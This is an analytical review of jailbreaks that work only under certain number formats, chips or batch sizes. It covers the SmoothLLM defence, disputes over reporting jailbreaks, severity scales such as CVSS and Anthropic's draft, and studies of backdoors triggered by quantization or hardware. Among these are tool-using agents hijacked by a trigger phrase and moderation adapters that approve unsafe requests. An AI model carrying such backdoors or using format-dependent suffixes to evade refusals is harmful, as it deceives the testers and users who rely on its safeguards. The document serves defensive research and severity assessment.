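If small changes break an attack, a defender can make them on purpose. Robey, Wong and colleagues built a defence called SmoothLLM on this idea in 2023, after finding that suffixes from automated searches tend to stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each incoming prompt and alters a random share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the program checks whether most of the answers are refusals. The user gets one of the answers from the majority.

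The vote turns a moderately brittle attack into one that rarely works. Let α be the probability that a random alteration breaks the attack, and let *N* be the number of copies, chosen odd to avoid ties. The defence blocks the attack if more than half the copies break it:

P(blocked) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ⁻ᵗ*, summed over all *t* > *N*/2.

Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With nine copies and α = 0.8, the defence blocks the attack 98% of the time. With α = 0.4, it blocks only 27%, which is worse than altering a single copy and skipping the vote. So the defence works well against brittle attacks but helps attacks that survive most alterations.

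Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes to below 1% on several models. It also resisted a version of the search that they had adapted to the defence. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the same people designed the defence and the adapted attack, and a better search might find suffixes that survive most alterations. SmoothLLM was much less effective against persuasive jailbreaks in ordinary prose, which still work with a few typos. It also multiplies the computation needed for every request by the number of copies.

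This partly supports the practical view, because a provider that uses such a defence has good reason to worry less about brittle suffixes. But SmoothLLM exploits brittleness to changes in the text, whereas a configuration-dependent attack fails when the text stays the same and the arithmetic changes. A suffix whose search stopped at its first success is probably brittle in both ways, because altering a few characters should undo most of the search's progress. For an ordinary request that happens to land on a near-tie, however, typos could push the result either way, so α would be close to 0.5 and the vote would be little better than random.

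A defender could instead vote over numerical configurations by sending the same prompt to several kinds of chip and comparing the answers. This would catch an attack that works on only one of them. It would not help the owner of the INT4 laptop copy, who has only one chip and no reason to run the model nine times.

### Who decides that a finding is unreliable

The practical view can lead a developer to close a report before anyone has tried to improve the attack. A suffix that barely works may need only a few more rounds of search to become reliable. If the developer tries the prompt once, gets a refusal and closes the report, only an attacker has a reason to run those extra rounds. Some researchers made a similar mistake in a 2017 dispute over altered road signs, when they took early failures as a sign that such attacks would stay unreliable.

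Developers can reply that they have no time to investigate every report that fails to replicate, and that the researcher can strengthen the attack and resubmit it. That is fair when the researcher has the model's weights. On a public service, though, the researcher can't see the batch size or the chip, and so can't supply details that replication may require. The developer can see both, and could send the reported prompt a few dozen times to each type of server it runs. This would cost very little and reveal many configuration-dependent attacks.

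The other objection is that developers judge the severity of findings against their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe conditions in which a company could dismiss a report as unreliable without anyone noticing, though they don't allege that companies do this. Companies often use unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to understate the findings because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings and promise no action. Non-disclosure agreements keep the evidence private. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so no outsider could check a rejected attack on other hardware.

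Barton-Cooper also reports sending SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated response. This suggests that reliability sometimes doesn't matter, since a company can ignore even a strong report.

Developers sometimes have good grounds for rejecting a claim. In June 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a researcher's published bypass of Fable 5 was not a true jailbreak. The researcher had got the model to continue after it refused, but separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous uses, and getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable them. Anthropic knows better than anyone which safeguards matter, but it also chose the definition of "true jailbreak" that it used to reject the finding.

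Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a stake in this, because they find jailbreaks and want developers to act on them. They slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak, since Anthropic has an email address for such reports. They do credit Anthropic with a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but lets anyone submit without a non-disclosure agreement.

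Their remedies are published grading criteria, appeals to an independent expert and, eventually, an outside organisation that forwards reports to every affected developer. Such an organisation would be especially useful for fragile attacks. Developers run different chips and software, so an attack on a widely used open model that fails to replicate at one company might work every time at another.

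## The view that it counts but fragility lowers its severity

Testers can record every reproducible failure as a vulnerability and give it a severity score based on how hard it is to exploit. An adversarial suffix that works on only one chip would be recorded like any other flaw, but with a lower score than a suffix that works everywhere. The developer couldn't close the report after one failed attempt to reproduce the attack, though the tester also couldn't demand an emergency fix just because it worked once.

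Software security has rated vulnerabilities roughly this way for about two decades, so a severity scale already exists. Whether it suits fragile attacks depends on how it treats a condition such as "only in INT4".

### How CVSS treats difficulty and conditions

The standard scale for the severity of software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams. The current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), uses scores from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

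The vendor or an outside analyst sets the Base score by rating the flaw itself. Customers can then adjust the score with Threat metrics, which cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and Environmental metrics, which cover their own systems. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, CVSS measures severity, not risk. It doesn't consider how many customers are affected, so a jailbreak of an INT4 file gets the same score whether ten people run the file or ten thousand. Those who count only attacks that work under ordinary conditions would treat the two cases very differently.

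Two Base metrics rate how difficult an attack is. One of them, Attack Complexity, covers what an attacker must do to get around the system's built-in defences. It is High if, for example, the attacker has to defeat memory randomisation or steal a secret key, and Low if the attack works repeatedly without any such step. The number of attempts does not affect the rating.

Attack Requirements, new in version 4.0, covers conditions that arise from how a system runs and were not introduced for security. It is None if the attack works in all or most instances of the vulnerability, and Present if the attack depends on specific deployment or execution conditions. One of FIRST's examples is a race condition, in which the attack succeeds only if events occur in a particular order. The attacker can't fully control the timing and may need several attempts. Checkmarx, a software security company, rates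 Attack Requirements as Present for a well-known race condition in the remote-login program OpenSSH.

If an attack needs a specific configuration, FIRST requires the scorer to assume that the system is in that configuration and not to let the need for it affect any Base metric, including Attack Requirements. This rule may exclude a dependence on rounding from Attack Requirements, even though it seems to fit there because rounding is a by-product of how a system runs.

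FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 limited this rule to reasonable configurations. A configuration is unreasonable if it deliberately makes the system vulnerable, for instance by switching off security features, or if the vendor has explicitly warned customers never to use it. INT4 is a reasonable configuration for most published models because converting models to it is routine. A developer who stated that nobody should run the model below 8 bits could reasonably argue that an INT4 failure falls outside the rule.

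Some security companies describe version 4.0 differently. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* says that a flaw requiring a non-default configuration has higher attack requirements and so a lower score. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* gives the example of a file-transfer program that attackers can exploit only if its owner has enabled a particular protocol. Both readings conflict with the rule set by FIRST, which owns the standard. The confusion is understandable, though, because FIRST's definition of Attack Requirements also mentions deployment conditions, and the specification doesn't clearly distinguish those from configurations.

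One workable rule is to lower the severity only if the condition the attack needs changes while the system is running. The number format stays fixed until someone reloads the model, so the scorer should take INT4 as given. The batch size on a public service changes from moment to moment, so a suffix that works only at one batch size resembles a race condition, and Attack Requirements should be Present. The same goes for a suffix that works on only one type of chip when the service sends each request to whichever chip is free.

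Scorers are unlikely to apply any such line consistently. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025) lists a flaw whose Attack Complexity GitHub rated Low and NIST rated High, because NIST had identified a race condition. Version 3.1 had no separate metric for such conditions, but version 4.0 should at least settle which metric covers a race condition.

FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and a good deal about the target, including its general configuration. So CVSS deliberately doesn't lower the score for the work of searching for a near-tie or guessing the number format on someone else's server, even though that work was a large part of the practical case against fragile attacks.

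### Scoring the INT4 copy

Suppose a small company offers the INT4 copy as a chatbot that anyone can use without an account. The harmful prompt works on it every time, while the BF16 copy always refuses. A scorer might rate the flaw as follows.

| Metric | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Anyone can send the prompt over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The prompt works every time, with no further safeguard to defeat |
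| Attack Requirements | None or Present | Depends on whether the scorer takes INT4 as given |
| Privileges Required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Integrity impact | Low | The model produces text that its developer meant to prevent |
| All other impacts | None | The attacker steals no data and disrupts no service |

The integrity rating is the most doubtful step. CVSS defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, but a harmful answer may be accurate. A strict scorer could therefore rate every impact None, which gives a score of 0. A scorer who regards the answer as a direct and serious consequence could rate integrity High.

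Version 4.0 combines the ratings using expert judgments rather than a simple formula. FIRST sorted 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and spread the resulting order over the available scores. Each group has a top score, and a combination milder than the worst in its group can score lower by part of the gap to the next group down. khulnasoft's *Update cvss.js*, a code file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces the table of top scores. The INT4 case falls in a group with a top score of 6.9 if Attack Requirements is None, and 6.3 if it is Present. It gets the full top score either way, because there is no group with milder impacts below it.

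The case scores 6.9 under FIRST's rule and 6.3 if the scorer counts INT4 as a condition, both of which are Medium. Changing other features of the case, one at a time, gives quite different results.

| Situation | INT4 taken as given | INT4 counted as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| No account needed | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Attacker needs a basic account that someone else must grant | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| No account needed, public demonstration but no known attacks | 5.5 | 2.9 |
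| No account needed, High integrity impact | 8.7 | 8.2 |

The INT4 condition lowers the open chatbot's score by 0.6 points and lowers the score of the chatbot with accounts by 3.0, from Medium to Low. This difference comes from how FIRST ranked whole combinations and then fitted the ranks into bands, not from anything about rounding, so a gap between two scores does not measure any particular quantity.

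The table can also give the same score to attacks of different difficulty. It combines Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements into one two-level grade, which falls when either metric takes its harder value. Suppose the chatbot's prompt works only in INT4 and the attacker must also defeat a separate security measure. The score is 6.3 whether the scorer counts one of these obstacles or both.

CVSS handles configuration dependence better in its Environmental metrics. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the Base score describes a reasonable worst case in an environment without mitigations, and each customer is supposed to refine it. A company that runs only the BF16 copy could set the integrity impact to None for its own systems and get a score of 0, while the company with the INT4 chatbot keeps 6.9. These two scores describe the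 test case much better than a single 6.3. But customers have to make this adjustment themselves, and Resilient Cyber's newsletter essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) observes that most organisations never did so for ordinary software.

### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

CVSS rates damage to computer systems, but the harm from a jailbreak usually comes from what someone does with the answer. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which starts from the answer. It covers jailbreaks that help with hacking, and graders score each one on four axes.

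| Axis | What it measures | How fragility could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | An expert has to pick the useful outputs from many bad ones |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | The technique works on only one software vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The attacker has to coax the model and retry |
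| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, which scores 0 |

Graders add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Capability gain is measured against what other tools can already do, so it changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would be CJS-0. By the same logic, a fragile jailbreak gives attackers very little if a freely available model will answer the same question without one.

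According to Anthropic, unreliability lowers a jailbreak's capability gain because the attacker needs expert judgment to tell good outputs from bad ones, and the jailbreak was supposed to replace that judgment. This reasoning applies when a model produces fifty plausible exploits of which two work, but it hardly applies when a suffix gets 48 refusals and two correct exploits, because anyone can recognise a refusal.

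Retries fit better under ease of weaponization. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale (30 June, quoted by Resilient Cyber), a jailbreak scores low on this axis if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. But the axis measures human effort, and a short script can resend a prompt hundreds of times unattended, so a grader who follows the definition closely would deduct very little for retries alone.

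Breadth is separate from fragility, although the two often go together. A suffix tuned to one request about one software flaw scores 0 for breadth even if it works on every chip, while a technique that unlocks dozens of hacking tasks could score high even if it works only in INT4.

None of the four axes, as Anthropic describes them, covers dependence on the deployment stack, the hardware and software through which users reach a model. A grader scoring the INT4 case would first have to decide which copy of the model to grade. The prompt works on the first try on the INT4 copy, so it deserves a high score for ease of weaponization there, but it never works on the BF16 copy, where the capability gain is zero. This omission matters much more for a model with public weights than for one that its developer serves in only one way.

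The draft also lets graders raise a jailbreak's level above the initial total, but not lower it below that total. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other findings, or if an unreliable technique produces severe outputs. But a grader who realises afterwards that a jailbreak works on only one type of chip can't use discretion to lower its level. This is cautious, but it fits poorly with the idea that fragility should reduce severity.

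### What other jailbreak scores count

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (how easily the jailbreak can be put to use) among the system's criteria. These closely match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

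0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates

JEF = 10 × (0.25 *V* + 0.15 *M* + 0.3 *R* + 0.3 *F*),

where *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of subjects it can unlock, and *F* is the average quality of the outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95.

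The INT4 prompt affects one vendor and one model. With 0DIN's usual maximum of 5 vendors and 31 models, no other subjects and an assumed quality of 80%, it scores about 2.9. It would score the same if it also worked on the BF16 copy, which is the same model from the same vendor, because the formula has no term for reliability or configuration. (0DIN calls some jailbreaks "brittle", but it means that they work on few subjects.) The terms for vendors and models may reflect some fragility indirectly, because a jailbreak that works on many companies' models has probably worked on several kinds of chip and software.

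### Rare and impossible

The main objection to all these scales is that their ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them, like first, second and third place in a race. Adding such ratings treats the distances as equal, and high ratings for everything else can mask a low rating for likelihood. As a result, you can't tell from the total whether an attack rarely works or never works.

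Under FIRST's definition of Attack Requirements, an attack gets the same rating whether it would "succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all" if the attacker did nothing about the conditions it depends on.

Anthropic's scale is less exposed to the complaint about distances, because its levels are meant to be exponential. If each point stands for a fixed multiple of danger, adding points amounts to multiplying dangers:

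log(harm × probability) = log(harm) + log(probability).

If each point stands for a factor of ten, an attack that works once in a thousand attempts should score three points less than one that always works. An attack that never works on a given system should lose infinitely many points, because the logarithm of the probability approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. An axis that stops at 0 can't represent that. Anthropic's rule that scoring ends when the capability gain is zero avoids this problem, but only if the grader scores each setup separately.

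According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, version 3.1 of CVSS gave each rating a number and multiplied the numbers for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction. None of those numbers could be zero, so even with multiplication, version 3.1 couldn't represent an impossible attack either.

The best reply is that triage needs a shared order more than exact measurements. A team that can fix three flaws this week has to know which three come first, and a rough scale is enough for that. Without a shared scale, each company grades reports by criteria that outsiders can't see, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain. Resilient Cyber fears that every developer and regulator will have its own scale and people will waste time translating between them. Anthropic presents its draft as a way for companies and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, which the dispute over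 Fable 5 in June showed they needed.

This reply works for chance-dependent attacks but is weaker for configuration-dependent ones, because no single severity score ranks them correctly in every setup. Suppose two suffixes produce the same answer, but one works on 1% of random draws in every setup, while the other always works in INT4 and never in BF16. Against a BF16 service, 300 attempts with the 1% suffix have about a 95% chance of at least one success, so that suffix is more severe. On an INT4 laptop, the INT4 suffix is more severe because it works at once, while the 1% suffix takes 100 attempts on average.

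The record of CVSS in ordinary software is also discouraging. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. Another alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A probability can distinguish rare from impossible, but this one relies on data about attacks that security companies observe, and a jailbreak on a private laptop produces no such data.

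These problems are good reasons to publish more than a number. FIRST already requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the full list of ratings behind it, so a reader can see whether the scorer rated Attack Requirements as Present. But the list doesn't include the specific condition the attack requires, so a race condition, a batch size of one and an INT4 copy all appear only as Present.

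## The view that dependence on one configuration can make an attack worse

A fourth view is that fragility should sometimes raise an attack's severity score, whereas the scales above either lower the score for fragility or ignore it. Suppose a company tests a model in BF16 but serves it to all its customers in INT4, and the INT4 copy answers harmful requests that the BF16 copy refuses. Every customer can get the harmful answers, just as they could if both copies failed. But the company would probably have noticed a failure in BF16 before release, and its tests can't detect this one.

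How much this matters depends on how good the tests are. Let *q* be the chance that they find a flaw that exists in the tested configuration, and let *r* be the share of use that takes place in an untested one. A flaw that exists everywhere gets past the tests with probability 1 − *q* and then affects all use. A flaw that exists only in the untested configuration always gets past them, but it affects only the share *r*. If the company fixes whatever it finds, the narrower flaw does more damage on average when

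*r* > 1 − *q*.

If tests find 95% of the flaws present in the configuration they run on, the narrower flaw is worse if its configuration accounts for more than 5% of use. If they find only 5%, that share must exceed 95%. So the argument works for failures that ordinary testing would have caught, but is weak for failures that testers would probably have missed anyway.

Tampered models provide the best examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model, and it usually appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. In the attacks below, all or part of the trigger is a deployment step that the victim routinely carries out. Szász and colleagues used the same principle when they planted neurons that misbehaved only under certain orders of addition.

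### A backdoor that depends on the chip

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues imagine a company that develops on one kind of chip and runs its service on another. An attacker supplies the model, perhaps through a public download site, and wants it to mislabel a chosen image only on the service's chips. Anyone who later investigates the mistake on a development machine will see the image labeled correctly.

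The tampering puts the chosen image close to a tie between two labels, so that rounding differences between the chips determine which label it gets. Möller and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers and five Nvidia GPU platforms, including an A100 split by software into virtual GPUs. They made 100 attempts for each pair of platforms, each with a new target image. In FP32, each platform's success rate, averaged over its pairings with the others, was at least 94%, except for one classifier on the ordinary and the split A100, which computed identical bits and so had no rounding differences to exploit. The tampered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

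FP32 therefore does not protect against a deliberate attack, even though it prevented most of the accidental differences in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The attacker can also make a single platform fail while all the others give the right answer, and this succeeded in 64% to 99% of attempts. For one classifier, moving the image close to a tie between two classes was enough in 56% of attempts, and further small changes to the weights raised the success rate to 96%.

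Each backdoor covers only the images that the attacker picked. Möller and colleagues found that the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective with a larger set. Testers are unlikely to try one of those few images by chance, even on the right chip, so *q* is low. The chip dependence mainly protects the attacker afterwards, because investigators who use the wrong machine will find nothing.

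These backdoors were less delicate than their dependence on rounding might suggest. They survived random input noise of up to about 1,000 rounding steps, though larger noise soon stopped them. Changing the batch size had no consistent effect. Depending on the model and the chips, the success rate stayed near 100% or fell to around 50%, 20% or almost zero. Running an FP32 model in mixed precision, which does part of the calculation in 16 bits, left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. The best defence was a little more training on clean images. A single step removed about 94% of the backdoors in the most resistant classifier and nearly all of them in the other two, probably because even a small change to the weights moves the image away from the tie.

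### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization gives an attacker much more freedom than a change of chip does, because many different models round to the same quantized one. If the levels are 0.05 apart, every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 becomes 0.15. An attacker can therefore publish a well-behaved full-precision model that rounds to a harmful one. Users produce the harmful version when they quantize the model to fit their hardware, even if they checked it after downloading it.

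*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this threat for image classifiers, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended it to large language models. At full precision, one of the second paper's tampered models wrote code without the tested security flaws in 82.6% of cases, compared with 70.5% for the original model, so a user who compared the two at full precision would have preferred the tampered one. In INT8, the tampered model's rate fell to 2.8%. The same model also wrote mostly insecure code in NF4 and FP4, two 4-bit formats, so the attacker didn't need to know which of the three formats a user would choose.

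Similar tampering can remove a model's refusals. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 520 harmful requests to a tampered version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. It complied with 2.5% of them in FP32 and with 94% to 96% in INT8, FP4 and NF4. They counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may have been useless. Still, a tester who sent a handful of the requests to a quantized copy would almost certainly have noticed the missing refusals. So *q* in the comparison above is close to 1, and the hidden flaw is worse than a general one even if few people quantize the model.

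Such an attack can do more harm through AI agents, which call software tools on a user's behalf and can cause damage before anyone reads their output. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) tampered with six tool-using models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters so that the quantized agents would misbehave when the input contained a trigger phrase, for example by calling a tool of the attacker's choice or recommending a particular travel company. The agents never did so at full precision. In whichever of the three quantized formats the attack worked best, they did so in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The trigger phrase can also appear in text that the agent reads while working. In a simulated banking task, an attacker-controlled memo led a quantized agent to copy a live account value into an outgoing transaction in all 20 attempts for each value, while the full-precision agent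 never did so in 100 attempts.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong format

An attacker who publishes a model can't control how other people quantize it, and a backdoor built for one format may fail in another. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tested this with two translation models that swapped "friend" and "enemy" when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. They built the backdoors for INT8 and also tested them in three 4-bit formats. The table gives the share of friend-or-enemy terms that each model reversed.

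| Translation model | INT8 | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The NLLB-200 backdoor gave very different results in different 4-bit formats, so the number of bits doesn't settle whether it survives. In two other models, a planted political slant disappeared almost completely in the 4-bit formats. Dardini and colleagues found that changing how they prepared the NLLB-200 backdoor raised its success in NF4 from 46% to 72%, with no measurable loss of translation quality. They ran each experiment only once, on models of about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

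Liu and Yan found a similar split between two popular quantization methods they had not targeted. Their backdoor worked in 87% of cases under AWQ and in none under GPTQ. They attribute the difference to rounding. AWQ rounds each weight independently, as the targeted formats do, whereas GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for the rounding errors in others.

Attackers can reduce this problem by training against several quantization methods at once. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tamper only with an adapter, a small add-on file that specialises the main model for one task. They designed a content-moderation adapter to approve a category of unsafe requests once the user had quantized the main model. A version trained against NF4 alone approved 92% of these requests in NF4, but at most 25% under four other methods. A version trained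 against all five approved between 48% and 94%, depending on the method. At full precision, this second version approved 7%, the same as an untampered adapter.

Across moderation and two other tasks, the broader adapters also worked 40% to 78% of the time with 4-bit toolkits that Li and colleagues had left out of training, but only 12% to 16% of the time with an 8-bit toolkit. A backdoor that fails in one format may therefore still work in another, so testing a single quantized version can't show that the others are safe.

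### Comparing the two versions

The obvious defence is to test the version that people will use. According to Dardini and colleagues, this would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. Li and colleagues tested an adapter on the same labelled examples before and after quantization, and rejected it if too many right decisions became wrong. This caught the tampered adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected honest ones in at most 4%. Inspecting the files is much less useful. Liu and Yan found that summary statistics of their tampered weights matched those of the clean model to three or four significant figures.

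The comparison works only if the examples include inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. Li and colleagues used 60 examples from each category of decision, which was enough to cover the unsafe requests. Liu and Yan's agents behave normally unless the input contains the trigger phrase, so someone could compare both versions on thousands of ordinary tasks and see no difference. Liu and Yan therefore recommend also searching for triggers.

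Another defence doesn't require guessing the trigger. Egashira and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of a tampered model before quantizing it, which pushed enough of them across rounding boundaries to break the backdoor. The share of the INT8 model's code that was secure rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on the benchmarks they used. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write working code, and they warn that even the smaller amount may have effects that benchmarks don't measure.

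### Failures that nobody planted

In all these experiments, an attacker arranged for the tests to miss the failure. An ordinary jailbreak can work in INT4 and fail in BF16 without anyone arranging it, so the results don't necessarily apply to such jailbreaks.

Song and colleagues' figures for the untampered Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the accidental effect can be much smaller. The model complied with 17 of the 520 harmful requests in FP32, 25 in INT8, 21 in FP4 and 14 in NF4, so the NF4 copy was slightly safer than the full-precision model. Likewise, Li and colleagues' honest moderation adapter wrongly approved 7% of the unsafe requests at full precision and no more than 10% under any of the five methods.

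Quantization can accidentally do a lot of other kinds of damage. A benign adapter that classified the sentiment of financial news scored 96 out of 100 at full precision and 79 under two of the methods. But its errors had no common direction, and it made the mistake the attacker wanted, calling negative news neutral, in at most about 4% of cases.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, studied both planted and accidental failures. A compiler rewrites a model to run faster on a given chip, which can change the order of additions. In the models they tampered with, the trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. They then examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all unaltered. In 31 of them, they found small sets of input features that changed the model's prediction after compilation.

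So failures of this kind exist in popular models without any tampering. Wang and colleagues' format-dependent jailbreak suffixes show this for language models too. But Chen and colleagues had to search for the failures they found, starting from inputs whose top two scores were almost equal. When they ran 100 randomly chosen images through each of three other classifiers, with three compilers and on two kinds of chip, compilation didn't change any labels.

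Defenders of the fourth view can reply that the gap between the tested and the deployed model is the same whether or not anyone planted the failure. Someone who gets bomb-making instructions from an INT4 copy is equally dangerous either way. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models can behave differently at full precision and still round to the same quantized copy. A good result at full precision therefore can't guarantee good behaviour after quantization, even if the developer is honest.

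A large gap can also open by accident, at least when the deployment step is further training. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) tampered with Llama-3.2-3B so that it would lose its safeguards when users fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own data). After fine-tuning on harmless coding examples, its jailbreak rate rose from 3.1% to 89.9%. The untampered model's rate also rose on the same data, from 4.4% to 42.7%, which shows that a developer's own tests can become badly out of date even when nobody has tampered with the model. Fine-tuning can change weights in ways that rounding doesn't, so these results are weak evidence of how often a change of chip or number format would have the same effect.

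The reply is a good reason to test the deployed version of every model, whoever made it, but a weaker reason to raise the severity of every accidental failure. If the prompt that works only on the INT4 copy is a plain harmful request of the kind found in standard test sets, the developer would almost certainly have caught it in BF16 if it had worked there. The dependence on INT4 therefore hid it, and a higher rating makes sense if many people use that copy. If the prompt is instead a gibberish suffix from an automated search, the developer would probably have missed it even if it had worked in BF16, so the dependence on INT4 hides very little and mainly limits how many people the suffix can affect.

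## What happens to an attack when the precision, chip or software changes

How much this matters depends on how often an attack on an untampered model works in one setup but fails in another. If most jailbreaks stop working when the number format changes, a test result from one setup is weak evidence about the others. If almost none do, fragile attacks are too rare to matter much.

Researchers who search for an input that produces different results in two numerical formats nearly always find one, but those who run existing prompts on a changed setup usually find few differences.

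### Searching for a split between two formats

Wang and colleagues' search program, PrecisionDiff, loads the same weights twice, in two number formats, and looks for a suffix that one copy refuses and the other answers. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which lowers the loss for a willing opening, by adding a loss for a refusal in the other format:

total loss = −log P₂(willing opening | request + suffix) − log P₁(refusal | request + suffix).

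Here P₂ comes from the copy that is meant to comply and P₁ from the copy that is meant to refuse. Each round combines the gradients from both copies, tries 512 candidate suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest total. Both copies then answer with greedy decoding, and the program records a hit if one complies and the other refuses. It runs for up to 500 rounds per request.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the share of requests for which the program got at least one hit.

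| Model | BF16 against FP16 | BF16 against INT16 | INT16 against INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

In the comparison of BF16 with FP16, a hit meant that the model refused in BF16 but answered in FP16. The first hit took 63 rounds on average, compared with 21 for INT16 against INT8. When both copies of the model used the same format, their outputs were identical to the last bit, so the difference in format caused the different responses.

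Coarser arithmetic does not explain why some suffixes fail in BF16 but work in FP16, because FP16 stores fractions more finely. With the roles reversed and a limit of 200 rounds, the program still found suffixes that fail in FP16 but work in BF16 for 52% to 72% of requests. Llama-2's rate was higher in reverse (72%) than in the original direction (68%), which contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that the original direction consistently works better. They suggest that it does so because safety training in BF16 fits the refusals to that format. They also suggest that 4-bit training made Guanaco less sensitive to format, but Llama-2 had lower rates than Guanaco in all three comparisons. The simpler reading is that many of these suffixes leave the model almost evenly balanced between refusing and answering, so a small rounding difference can change the result in either direction.

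Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that more than two-thirds of harmful requests can "bypass alignment solely by changing inference precision". Each request also needed a suffix, found by a search that had access to both copies of the model. The search targeted the boundary between refusing and complying, and for 84.0% of requests it found at least one case where one copy refused and the other complied. That figure doesn't measure how often jailbreaks fail when the format changes.

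Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary attacks for comparison. They ran standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient in FP16 for up to 200 rounds, with no attempt to make BF16 refuse. It still found a suffix that worked in FP16 but not in BF16 for 50% of requests on Vicuna, though for only 8% on Llama-2. Fuzzing and a genetic algorithm found such suffixes for 8% of requests on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. So an ordinary gradient search can pass through fragile suffixes quite often, at least on a weakly protected model. According to Wang and colleagues, it then tends to move on to suffixes that work in both formats, which makes it worse for finding splits but more useful to an attacker. They don't report how many of the final suffixes worked in both.

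The study also doesn't report rerunning any finished suffix on another chip, at another batch size or with another seed, which is its largest gap for judging fragile attacks. If a suffix works in FP16 by only a single rounding step, a new batch size could make it fail, and the attack is specific to one exact numerical configuration. If it works by a comfortable margin, it should work on nearly any machine that runs the model in FP16. The INT8 suffixes probably include more that work by a comfortable margin, because converting weights to INT8 shifts the scores further than changing the order of addition does.

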